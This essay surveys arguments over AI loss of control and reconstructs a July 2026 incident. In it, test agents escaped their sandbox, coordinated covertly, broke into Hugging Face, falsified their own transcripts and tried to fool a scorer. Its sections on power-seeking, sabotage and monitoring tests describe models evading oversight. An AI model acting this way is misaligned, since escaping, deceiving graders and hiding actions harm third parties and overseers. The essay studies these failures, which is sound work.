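Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI goals that its makers did not intend and cannot predict. They compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to have children but left them with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues say the book chapter making this argument contains almost no empirical research. On the book's website they found six lines of evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They argue that all of these behaviours are human rather than alien, and also rare. They say millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and hardly ever find one plotting against humanity.

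Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that people could raise the same doubt about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave well, and then insisted that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

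Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing it learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone raised where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

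Finally, Barnett and colleagues question the claim that people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to take control, and that those ideas must then work the first time on a system strong enough to take it. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between, comparable to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but not powerful enough to take over the world. AI systems at such a stage would sometimes resist control successfully, and people could learn from this, much as OpenAI made its models more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

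### Replies to the charge

S.K.'s LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers that essay point by point. S.K. disputes that all the strange behaviour is human, giving the example of GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also argues that human motives in AI systems would not be much comfort, given what people did in Nazi Germany, and that current models have not plotted against humanity because they would gain nothing by trying, since none could survive without people or take over.

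That last reply explains why nobody has seen a takeover, but it also removes a possible test. If models behave well whenever misbehaviour would fail, good behaviour in weak models is almost no evidence of how strong ones will behave. Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that this is the pattern they object to.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical rather than empirical. He argued that if he can work out how a system could deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about a more capable model, even though no present model can do it. This is a good argument that deception is possible, but to show that it is likely, he would also need evidence about what training tends to produce. Another commenter questioned how much control training gives engineers, since they can adjust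 every connection but do so with a fairly simple rule for scoring results, one that would easily fit into a strand of DNA.

Someone else on that forum objected to crediting MIRI with predicting the kinds of failure that modern systems show. In 1998, before MIRI existed, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. This is a fair reason to doubt that MIRI had special foresight, but it also means that trained systems have been pursuing something other than what their makers wanted for more than 25 years. That gives the theory some support, regardless of who noticed the problem first.

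Kokotajlo thinks the word "unfalsifiable" is misleading because evidence can only test one theory against another. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety predict the same events until it is too late, neither can be tested against the other. He considers this unfortunate for everyone, but no reason to prefer the theory of safety. A critic in the discussion replied that one theory is sometimes easier to refute than the other. An eruption tomorrow would refute the claim that a volcano will never erupt, but no number of quiet days would refute the claim that it will erupt some day. Kokotajlo answered that each quiet day would still count slightly against the second claim, as long as the person making it thought the volcano had some chance of erupting that day.

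Another critic pointed out that anyone who would have treated hostile chatbots as strong support for Yudkowsky and Soares must treat friendly ones as at least slight evidence against their view. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that training gives AI systems the wrong goals and that it mostly gives them the right ones. She thinks friendly chatbots are 80% likely if the goals are wrong, since a system trained to sound friendly would probably do so anyway, and 95% likely if the goals are right. Seeing friendly chatbots lowers her estimate that the goals are wrong from 50% to 46%, while seeing hostile ones would have raised it to 80%.

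How much the reader's estimate changes depends on what the theory implied beforehand. If she had thought friendly chatbots only 20% likely given the wrong goals, her estimate would have fallen to 17%. Barnett and colleagues don't say what the theory used to imply, and they leave open whether its defenders have reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit any observation. Arguing about the old essays can't settle this, because they contain no numbers. One participant noted that observations aren't always necessary, since a mathematician can become surer of something by thinking about it. But that confidence is only as good as the reasoning behind it, which other people have to be able to check.

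### What would count before it is too late

Some observations of systems that people can still control would separate the two theories.

| What people could check | For Yudkowsky and Soares | Against them |
|---|---|---|
| What models do with more freedom | They keep pursuing something nobody asked for, across unrelated tasks | They keep following instructions, even when they can't tell that anyone is testing them |
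| Whether repairs last | The misbehaviour returns in later models in forms that are harder to detect | It becomes rarer with each generation of models |
| Whether weaker overseers can catch stronger systems | They catch fewer attempts as the difference in ability grows | They go on catching nearly all of them |

How often overseers catch stronger systems is the nearest thing to an Elo rating for the conflict that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A company could tell one model to hide a flaw in a program and ask a weaker model, or a person, to find it. It could repeat the test with increasingly large gaps in ability to measure how quickly the overseer's advantages stop being enough. Such tests would show how strong each side is, but not whether a model would deceive anyone without being told to.

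The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, eight months after the Mechanize essay, is evidence of what models do with more freedom. It is hard to reconcile with steadily improving obedience, but people contained the agents and could study the incident. Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of outcome from systems strong enough to resist control in only some circumstances.

Good test results are harder to interpret than bad ones. S.K. notes that the best models can probably tell when they are being tested, so a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. Researchers could reduce this problem by examining models' internals or by designing tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary use. All the results would still come from systems too weak to take control. How far they apply to stronger systems depends on whether AI improves in small steps, which would give people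 time to repeat the tests, or in a jump past the strongest system tested.

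## Could many different paths lead to the same loss of control?

Yudkowsky and Soares can be confident about the outcome only if many different paths would lead to loss of control. Writers on AI risk give two main reasons to think they would. One is that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and stay switched on. The other is that competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI systems, whatever goals those systems have. The first reason concerns AI systems that work against human oversight, and the second concerns people who give oversight up, so either could hold even if the other is wrong.

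### A chess robot that resists the off switch

In a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said that even a chess-playing robot could do harm. If its only goal is to play good chess and it understands that it can't play once it's switched off, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. It also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them, and to take resources that would improve its game. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Nobody has to build in a wish to survive, because the goal and some understanding of the world are enough to give the robot these reasons.

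Omohundro also explains why AI systems might come to have consistent goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and other people could charge her for each leg of the trip. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws before anyone exploits them. But *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) says these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to counteract them.

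Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He lists five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had no other use for them.

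If Bostrom is right, people can expect a conflict with an AI without knowing its ultimate goal, which is the premise the chess argument lacked. He says they still couldn't predict its actions, since it might pursue these five things in ways nobody has thought of. He also makes exceptions for an agent with good advisers, which may not need to become cleverer, and for one with equally strong rivals, which may gain little by expanding.

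### Most goals in a small tree

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. A small invented example shows how it works. A robot can let its owner switch it off, or it can stay on and then choose one of three things to do:

- Switched off
- Stays on
  - Sorts parcels
  - Waters the plants
  - Waits in a corner

In this example, a goal gives the four endings 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in some order, so there are 24 possible goals. Being switched off gets the 4 points in six of them, and one of the three endings reached by staying on gets the 4 points in the other 18. Staying on is therefore the better choice under 75% of the possible goals, even though survival isn't part of any of them. If staying on led to 999 endings instead of three, it would be the better choice under 99.9% of the goals.

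The proof takes each goal that makes switching off the best choice and swaps the points for "switched off" and "sorts parcels", which produces a goal that favours staying on. Every goal that favours switching off has its own partner of this kind, so at least as many goals must favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds, whatever the scores, in any environment where one choice leads to all the endings the other does (after relabelling) and possibly more. They define power, roughly, as the best score an agent can expect to reach, averaged over many goals. In the small tree, that is 2.5 points for a robot that is off and 3.75 for one that stays on.

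They also apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Dying leads to a single "game over" ending, and staying alive leads to thousands of others. For most ways of scoring those endings, including ones unrelated to the game's own scoring, it is therefore best not to die straight away.

Turner and colleagues state the theorem's limits. It covers agents that always make the best possible choice, in a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. It treats every rearrangement of the points as equally important, although designers usually try to choose a good goal. The theorem is about keeping options open, and it is a conjecture that such agents would go on to gather resources at other people's expense. The researchers say they don't yet formally understand when, or even whether, agents that seek power in this sense tend to disempower others.

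### From most goals to a trained system

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions how much follows even if an AI's goals are random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably choose. He finds that she would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep her desires as they are, and choices that give her more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

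The two results differ partly because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible, stopping to collect resources just delays the milk. People often reply that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks minor already assumes something about Sia's desires.

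He also lets desires be about whole ways the world could turn out. In the small tree, "switched off" is a single ending, but the world carries on after someone switches off a robot, and the robot's goal may concern what happens next. A robot that wants the parcels sorted, and knows that a better robot will take over, has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

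- Power would help an agent achieve most goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses its own.

Only the third leads to a catastrophe, but the usual arguments support the first. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

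Thorstad attacks the theorem with an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the off switch with a set of harmless rooms that the robot can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. If the small tree has ten such rooms and still only three endings outside them, the best ending is in Dreamland for 10 out of every 13 goals. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most AI systems would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to fix. Or they could say that a sensible agent would treat the ten rooms as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it abandons the method of counting endings that made switching off look unattractive.

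Thorstad's last objection is that counting possible goals doesn't show which goals an AI will have. He could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values among these four options would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he narrowly avoided becoming one, because upbringing, like AI training, doesn't instill values at random.

### What the defenders can answer

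In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice. Their result covers many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. This answers the complaint that real systems are imperfect, but not Thorstad's last objection, because the result still concerns a whole population of possible agents. In a forum exchange, Jannes Elstner agreed that Turner's work doesn't show that a particular agent will probably seek power, but thought that later research by Victoria Krakovna, which extends the theorems to trained agents, comes closer.

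Defenders have a better answer to the bank robbery example, which is that Thorstad doesn't rob banks because he has other values that outweigh the money. His example therefore supports the idea that an agent without such values would be dangerous. The dispute is then about how reliably training produces such values. Defenders point out that training often produces something slightly different from what its designers wanted. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

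Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible reasons. The refusal shows that the model understands the moral point, but it is weaker evidence about what such a system would do during a long task when nobody has asked it a moral question. The agents that broke into Hugging Face the month after his paper did so even though they could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into companies.

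Critics of instrumental convergence disagree about whether a rational agent would tend to preserve its desires. Gallow thinks Bostrom was right that it would. Southan, Ward and Semler deny this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing that goal, because it no longer has the goal by the time its behaviour changes. The LessWrong post announcing the paper quotes a reply that developers will probably build AI systems that protect their goals anyway, since people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

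The theorem supports the claim that a capable agent with a long-term goal and no competing values would often have a reason to resist correction. A company that says its system would never resist therefore bears the burden of proof. But the theorem doesn't show how often systems will resist, or that a takeover is the expected result of building a capable AI.

### One sensible decision after another

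The second reason is that people could lose control even if no AI resists them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary incentives, without a sudden jump in what AI can do. These institutions serve people partly because voters and customers can steer them, and partly because they need people to function. A factory needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. When AI systems do the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

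Take the economy, starting with one insurance company, whose details are invented:

1. The insurer uses an AI system to assess claims, and an employee checks every decision. The cost of handling a claim falls from £20 to £8, and £6 of that pays for the check.
2. A rival stops checking small claims and cuts its premiums. The AI makes no more mistakes than the staff used to, so the first insurer does the same to keep its customers.
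3. A few years later hardly anyone at the company can assess a claim. Managers can no longer tell whether the system's judgement is getting worse, except by asking another AI system.
4. Garages, hospitals and banks have gone through the same steps. Their systems settle bills with the insurer's system faster than any person could follow.
5. Wages shrink to a small part of national income. Workers can't put pressure on anyone by striking, and companies care less about what households want to buy. The government now gets most of its revenue from automated companies, so it listens to them more and to voters less.

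Any of these managers could switch the system off at any time, but they might lose the business within months. A loss of control can therefore be very costly to reverse even when no machine is preventing it. Chin points out that no single agent causes this kind of loss and no single event defines it. The outcome also doesn't depend on which insurer moved first, or on whether the change began in insurance or freight.

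It is less clear that this would be a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, which requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control. Each system in the example does what its company wants. If a few owners could still agree to change course, somebody is in control, and the danger is that a small group holds too much power. But if changing course alone would ruin any owner, and the owners can't reach an agreement, nobody controls the systems as a group, even though each system does what its owner wants.

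### Does competition always win?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit's account and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's similar one, points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a strong assumption because AI companies need investors, chip factories, electricity and paying customers, and a country where most people have lost their income may not supply them for long. In the insurance example, households without wages would also stop buying insurance.

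Kulveit and co-authors could reply that their argument doesn't need any single great advance, so the damage could be done before progress stalled. Companies and governments might also keep the system going by buying from each other. But the last step of the example needs AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, and if progress stopped before that, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

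People can also make rules that override competitive pressure. An airline could save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators require two, and because the rule applies to every airline, none loses business by following it. A law requiring a qualified person to check insurance claims would work the same way at step 2, but it would be much harder to pass at step 5.

The reply is that, unlike insurers within a country, countries have no common regulator. A government that requires human checks may cause its companies to lose orders to foreign competitors, and it may be even less willing to slow down its army. The pressure to delegate is therefore strongest where rivals have no common authority, so competition between states makes the outcome more robust than competition within them does. Kulveit and co-authors accept that people can prevent the outcome, but they think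 this would take international coordination and major changes in how societies work.

### How the routes multiply

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over people. In the first, the first dangerous system needs far less computing power than the world already has, so it can quickly run many copies of itself. In the second, an AI designs faster hardware and runs on it, which lets it design the next generation sooner. In the third, an AI improves its own software. In the fourth, AI systems slowly take over more of the economy because people profit from handing over control. These routes can also combine. For example, an AI that has gradually gained a great deal of power might then find a way to improve itself suddenly.

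Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds more ways for events to differ. An AI may not need enough of an advantage to dominate the world, because a smaller one, which he calls a major strategic advantage, could be enough to cause a catastrophe. It could gain its independence by escaping, or because someone releases it, or it could stay where it is while people do whatever it advises. There may be one such system or several. Two levels of advantage, four routes to capability, three routes to independence and two possible numbers of systems give

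2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations.

A list like this helps against a critic who blocks one route and declares the problem solved. Perfect containment would rule out escape, but 32 of the 48 combinations don't involve an escape. The list is much less useful for estimating the total risk, because the number of combinations depends partly on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Splitting "escapes" into escaping over a network and escaping on a stolen drive would raise the total to 64 without making the world more dangerous. Thorstad's Dreamland exploits the same weakness in counting branches.

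### What the routes have in common

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's chain of necessary conditions with Soares's set of alternatives and points out that real disasters can mix the two. A disaster might happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third one does. Applied to the two reasons in dispute here, the structure looks roughly like this:

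loss of control = [(an AI has a reason to seize power AND is able to) OR (competition makes people hand over control)] AND nobody reverses it in time.

Thorstad's and Gallow's objections apply only to the first pair of conditions. If training reliably gave AI systems values that outweighed any use they had for power, nearly all the routes by which an AI turns on people would close, however many Sotala listed. But the insurance company would carry on as before. Likewise, a treaty that removed the pressure to delegate would not stop a system that was already hiding its goals.

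Every route depends on the last condition and on AI that can outdo or replace people in most of what they do. As with the forecasters' pathways, a sceptic who doubts either of these shared steps has reason to doubt every route, however many there are.

### Noticing and correcting

People who expect to keep control often rely on that last condition. In a LessWrong discussion of Sotala's posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a participant observed that the proposed responses to advanced AI are also disjunctive, since any one of them might succeed. Developers might learn to train systems that don't want power. A test might expose a deceptive model, a rival company's AI might report it, or governments might agree to stop after a frightening accident. Nobody can say beforehand which of these will happen, but an optimist can argue that they don't need to know, just as Yudkowsky and Soares don't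 need to know how the AI would win.

People have corrected serious mistakes before. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to phase down the chemicals that caused it, even though the companies responsible were making money from them. The ozone layer is now recovering. Leaded petrol is a less comforting case. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. That correction took nearly a century, and people might not have that long if an AI were gaining power.

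How well correction works also depends on how often people have to do it. Suppose there are 20 serious failures, each of which would become permanent unless people reversed it. If people have a 95% chance of reversing each one, the chance that at least one becomes permanent is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they have a 99.9% chance of reversing each one, it is 2%. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the risk from the next, the total risk would never exceed twice the risk from the first.

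The strongest reason to doubt that past corrections are a guide is that an AI might resist correction, whereas problems like ozone depletion did not. An AI with a reason to avoid correction would treat its overseers' safeguards as problems to solve, as Omohundro says of any barrier between a system and its goal. Bostrom adds that such an AI might cooperate while that served its goal and stop as soon as it didn't. People would then have no earlier failures to learn from, unless weaker systems had already been caught trying to avoid correction.

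Gradual disempowerment poses a different problem. Nothing is hidden at the insurance company, but no accident prompts a response either, and by step 3 the people who would have noticed something wrong have left. The remedy also depends on the route. A commenter on Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* assumes that remedies exist but finds it hard to say what they are. For example, regulation might help if many companies came to run their daily business with early forms of general AI, but even then many of its details would have to be right.

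Counting the ways to keep control is no more informative than counting the ways to lose it. An optimist could split "governments agree to stop" into 50 versions, one for each government that might propose it first. It would be more useful to record how quickly people notice that they have lost control of an AI system, how long they take to stop it, and whether the repair prevents the next case. People can learn from such a record only if they first establish what happened in each case.

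## Can an AI incident be reconstructed after it has happened?

Investigators have reconstructed most of what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They are less sure why the agents did it, and people still disagree about what caused the break-in.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Tens of thousands of agents worked on these tasks at once. OpenAI meant each agent to work without internet access or contact with the others, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving each other messages in a software library that they all used. They reached the internet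 through previously unknown flaws and found Hugging Face login details that people had left in public. They used these to get into Hugging Face's systems in search of material related to the test.

### Who noticed, and when

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using such messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
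| 27 June | An alarm leads security staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the library, which wipes the messages |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alarm at OpenAI leads its staff to the connection |
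| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alarm on 19 July went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While responding, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials in response to the break-in. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

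OpenAI took 11 days to notice what had begun on 8 July, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. OpenAI's earlier repair had lasted about two days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint describes another escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly noticed this escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

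### What the investigators had to work with

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face separately recovered about 17,600 actions on its own side.

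The investigators' understanding of the incident changed as they received more data. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that wrote them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and put the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had, which raised the coverage to just over 90%. The investigators didn't discover until the third visit that some agents had falsified their own transcripts by appearing to run one command while running another. A report based on the first set would have left this out. They found it in at least 96 transcripts, always as small and obvious tests.

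METR is confident about the main sequence of events and about two facts that matter for safety. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. A handful considered telling a human what was happening, but the investigators found none that tried.

Other findings are less certain. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. Agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages for the investigators. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages before they were copied, but cannot exclude it.

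The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One described how an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to check the first one's account, said it might have overstated the problem because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

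OpenAI also set the dates and the questions, and it could remove confidential information before publication. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. METR admits it kept in mind while editing that companies might stop inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions.

### What did the agents want?

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Five weeks later, the METR and Redwood investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

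The difference arose because, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended weakness, so they wanted to make it look as if they had found the flag that way. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, and they could have passed by submitting the one they had calculated.

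To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label every motive it found.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
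| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 had one of the top two motives and 89 had the other, so at least 86 had both, and these counts can't show which mattered more. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. A worked solution that used the intended weakness would also have satisfied the imagined scorer.

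The agents' actions are better evidence than the labels. Many already had their flags and believed their tasks were impossible, so an answer key would have been little use to them. One of the leading agents seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the computers running the test. OpenAI agreed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's report, that reasoning about the scorer had kept many agents attacking for days after they had the flag. Yet OpenAI's technical report, also published that day, still described agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's account fits the behaviour better, at least for most of the agents.

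Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own systems. Its investigators thought the agents were after the test's reference solutions, which was a sensible guess given the files the agents opened. Only the agents' written reasoning showed that most of them had another purpose.

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act. Investigators can read these thoughts like notes a suspect made during a crime, which are usually more reliable than his later account. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its task, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it".

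But a model's notes can omit what influenced it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The agents in July may also have picked up their reasons from each other, since they read the message board before deciding to join. Some had no clear reason to give. METR found that agents were often just looking for something interesting to share.

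A claim about motive is also a claim about what an agent would have done if things had been different. If the agents targeted Hugging Face to get the scorer's code, they would presumably have left it alone had the code been freely available. The best way to check would be to rerun the test with the code available, but the investigators couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which was outside the scope of this one.

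How to prevent a repeat depends on what the agents wanted. If agents only want the answers, a company can keep the answers out of reach, but an agent that wants to mislead its grader has a reason to tamper with any record the grader might use. In this case the agents were trying to fool a machine and rarely wrote about hiding from people, but human investigators later relied on some of the transcripts the agents had falsified.

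### When a full record doesn't settle the cause

Financial regulators faced a similar problem after 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. Computers had logged every trade, but the two federal agencies that oversee the markets took almost five months to publish a joint report. The report's account begins with an investment firm whose program sold $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of these and traded them rapidly among themselves, other buyers withdrew, and prices collapsed.

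CME Group, which ran the exchange, objected the next day. It said the firm had accounted for less than 9% of trading while it was selling, and had made more than half of its sales after prices started to recover. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whom the official report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later studied the order data and concluded that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

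These people mostly agreed on the order of events but disagreed about whether prices would have collapsed without the large sale or without Sarao. No one can determine that from a log, because a log records only what happened.

The Hugging Face case has several possible causes. OpenAI blames impossible tasks, models that had learned never to give up, and messages that drew other agents away from their work, a combination it calls rare and unexpected. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors point to the scoring. An agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which reports their view by way of Fortune, also counts the incident among more than 100 in which agents from leading companies left their test environments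 and attacked outsiders. Those incidents surely vary a lot in severity, but if the count is even roughly right, OpenAI's rare combination can't be the whole explanation.

The cause investigators identify also affects the remedy they choose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company at first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models' own misaligned strategies had driven it. Better security would have seemed a sufficient remedy under the first explanation but not the second.

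AI developers can repeat a test with one condition changed, an advantage over market regulators, who can't rerun the events of 6 May 2010. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitGym to measure how often a model attacks outside systems, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ordinary customers could reduce the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show why the models were inclined to attack.

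### What anyone had foreseen

People had predicted the general kind of behaviour long before July 2026. In 2008 Omohundro imagined a chess robot that would break into other machines. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles collecting points instead. A close precedent came in September 2024, when OpenAI reported that one of its o1 models had met a broken task in a similar hacking test, gained access to the system running the test, and got the flag that way. On 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the break-in, METR published a report on agents that often broke rules and acted deceptively when tasks were hard.

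Some of these predictions deserve little credit for matching the incident, because AI systems were already widely known to game their tests. Nobody seems to have published the bolder forecast that by the end of 2026, agents under test would break into another company without being told to. The *AI 2027* scenario came fairly close. In its January 2027 chapter, a safety team concludes that the company's newest AI might be able to hack into servers and hide there if it escaped. The real agents did the hacking six months earlier than that, but they made little effort to hide from people.

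Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample wanted computers or login details that might be useful later, as Omohundro's and Bostrom's accounts of instrumental convergence would predict. But both accounts also predict that agents will protect their own existence, and many of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Defenders of the theory could reply that an agent with no hope of passing had nothing left to protect. That may be right, but then whether an agent tries to survive depends on its goals and situation, which is close to what Gallow argued.

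The route was harder to predict, because someone would have had to know that a software library could serve as a message board, that many tasks were impossible, and that the agents would believe in a check that OpenAI never ran. Small accidents also affected what happened. Agents had started another message board five hours before the main one, but it never caught on. If the ExploitGym paper hadn't described the second check, the agents might well have handed in their flags and stopped.

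TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports the California attorney general's argument that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI had chosen to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without enough supervision. His case depends on whether this kind of behaviour was foreseeable, so he doesn't need to show that anyone could have predicted the route the attack took. No court has tested the claim yet.

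### Why it looks obvious now

Anyone who judges what OpenAI should have foreseen already knows what happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who later ran the fault-tree experiment about cars that won't start, measured how such knowledge affects judgment. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some weren't told the outcome and estimated the chances of four possible ones. Others were also told that one of the four had happened, then estimated how likely each had been, given the facts in the account.

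| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate by those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| The British win | 34% | 57% |
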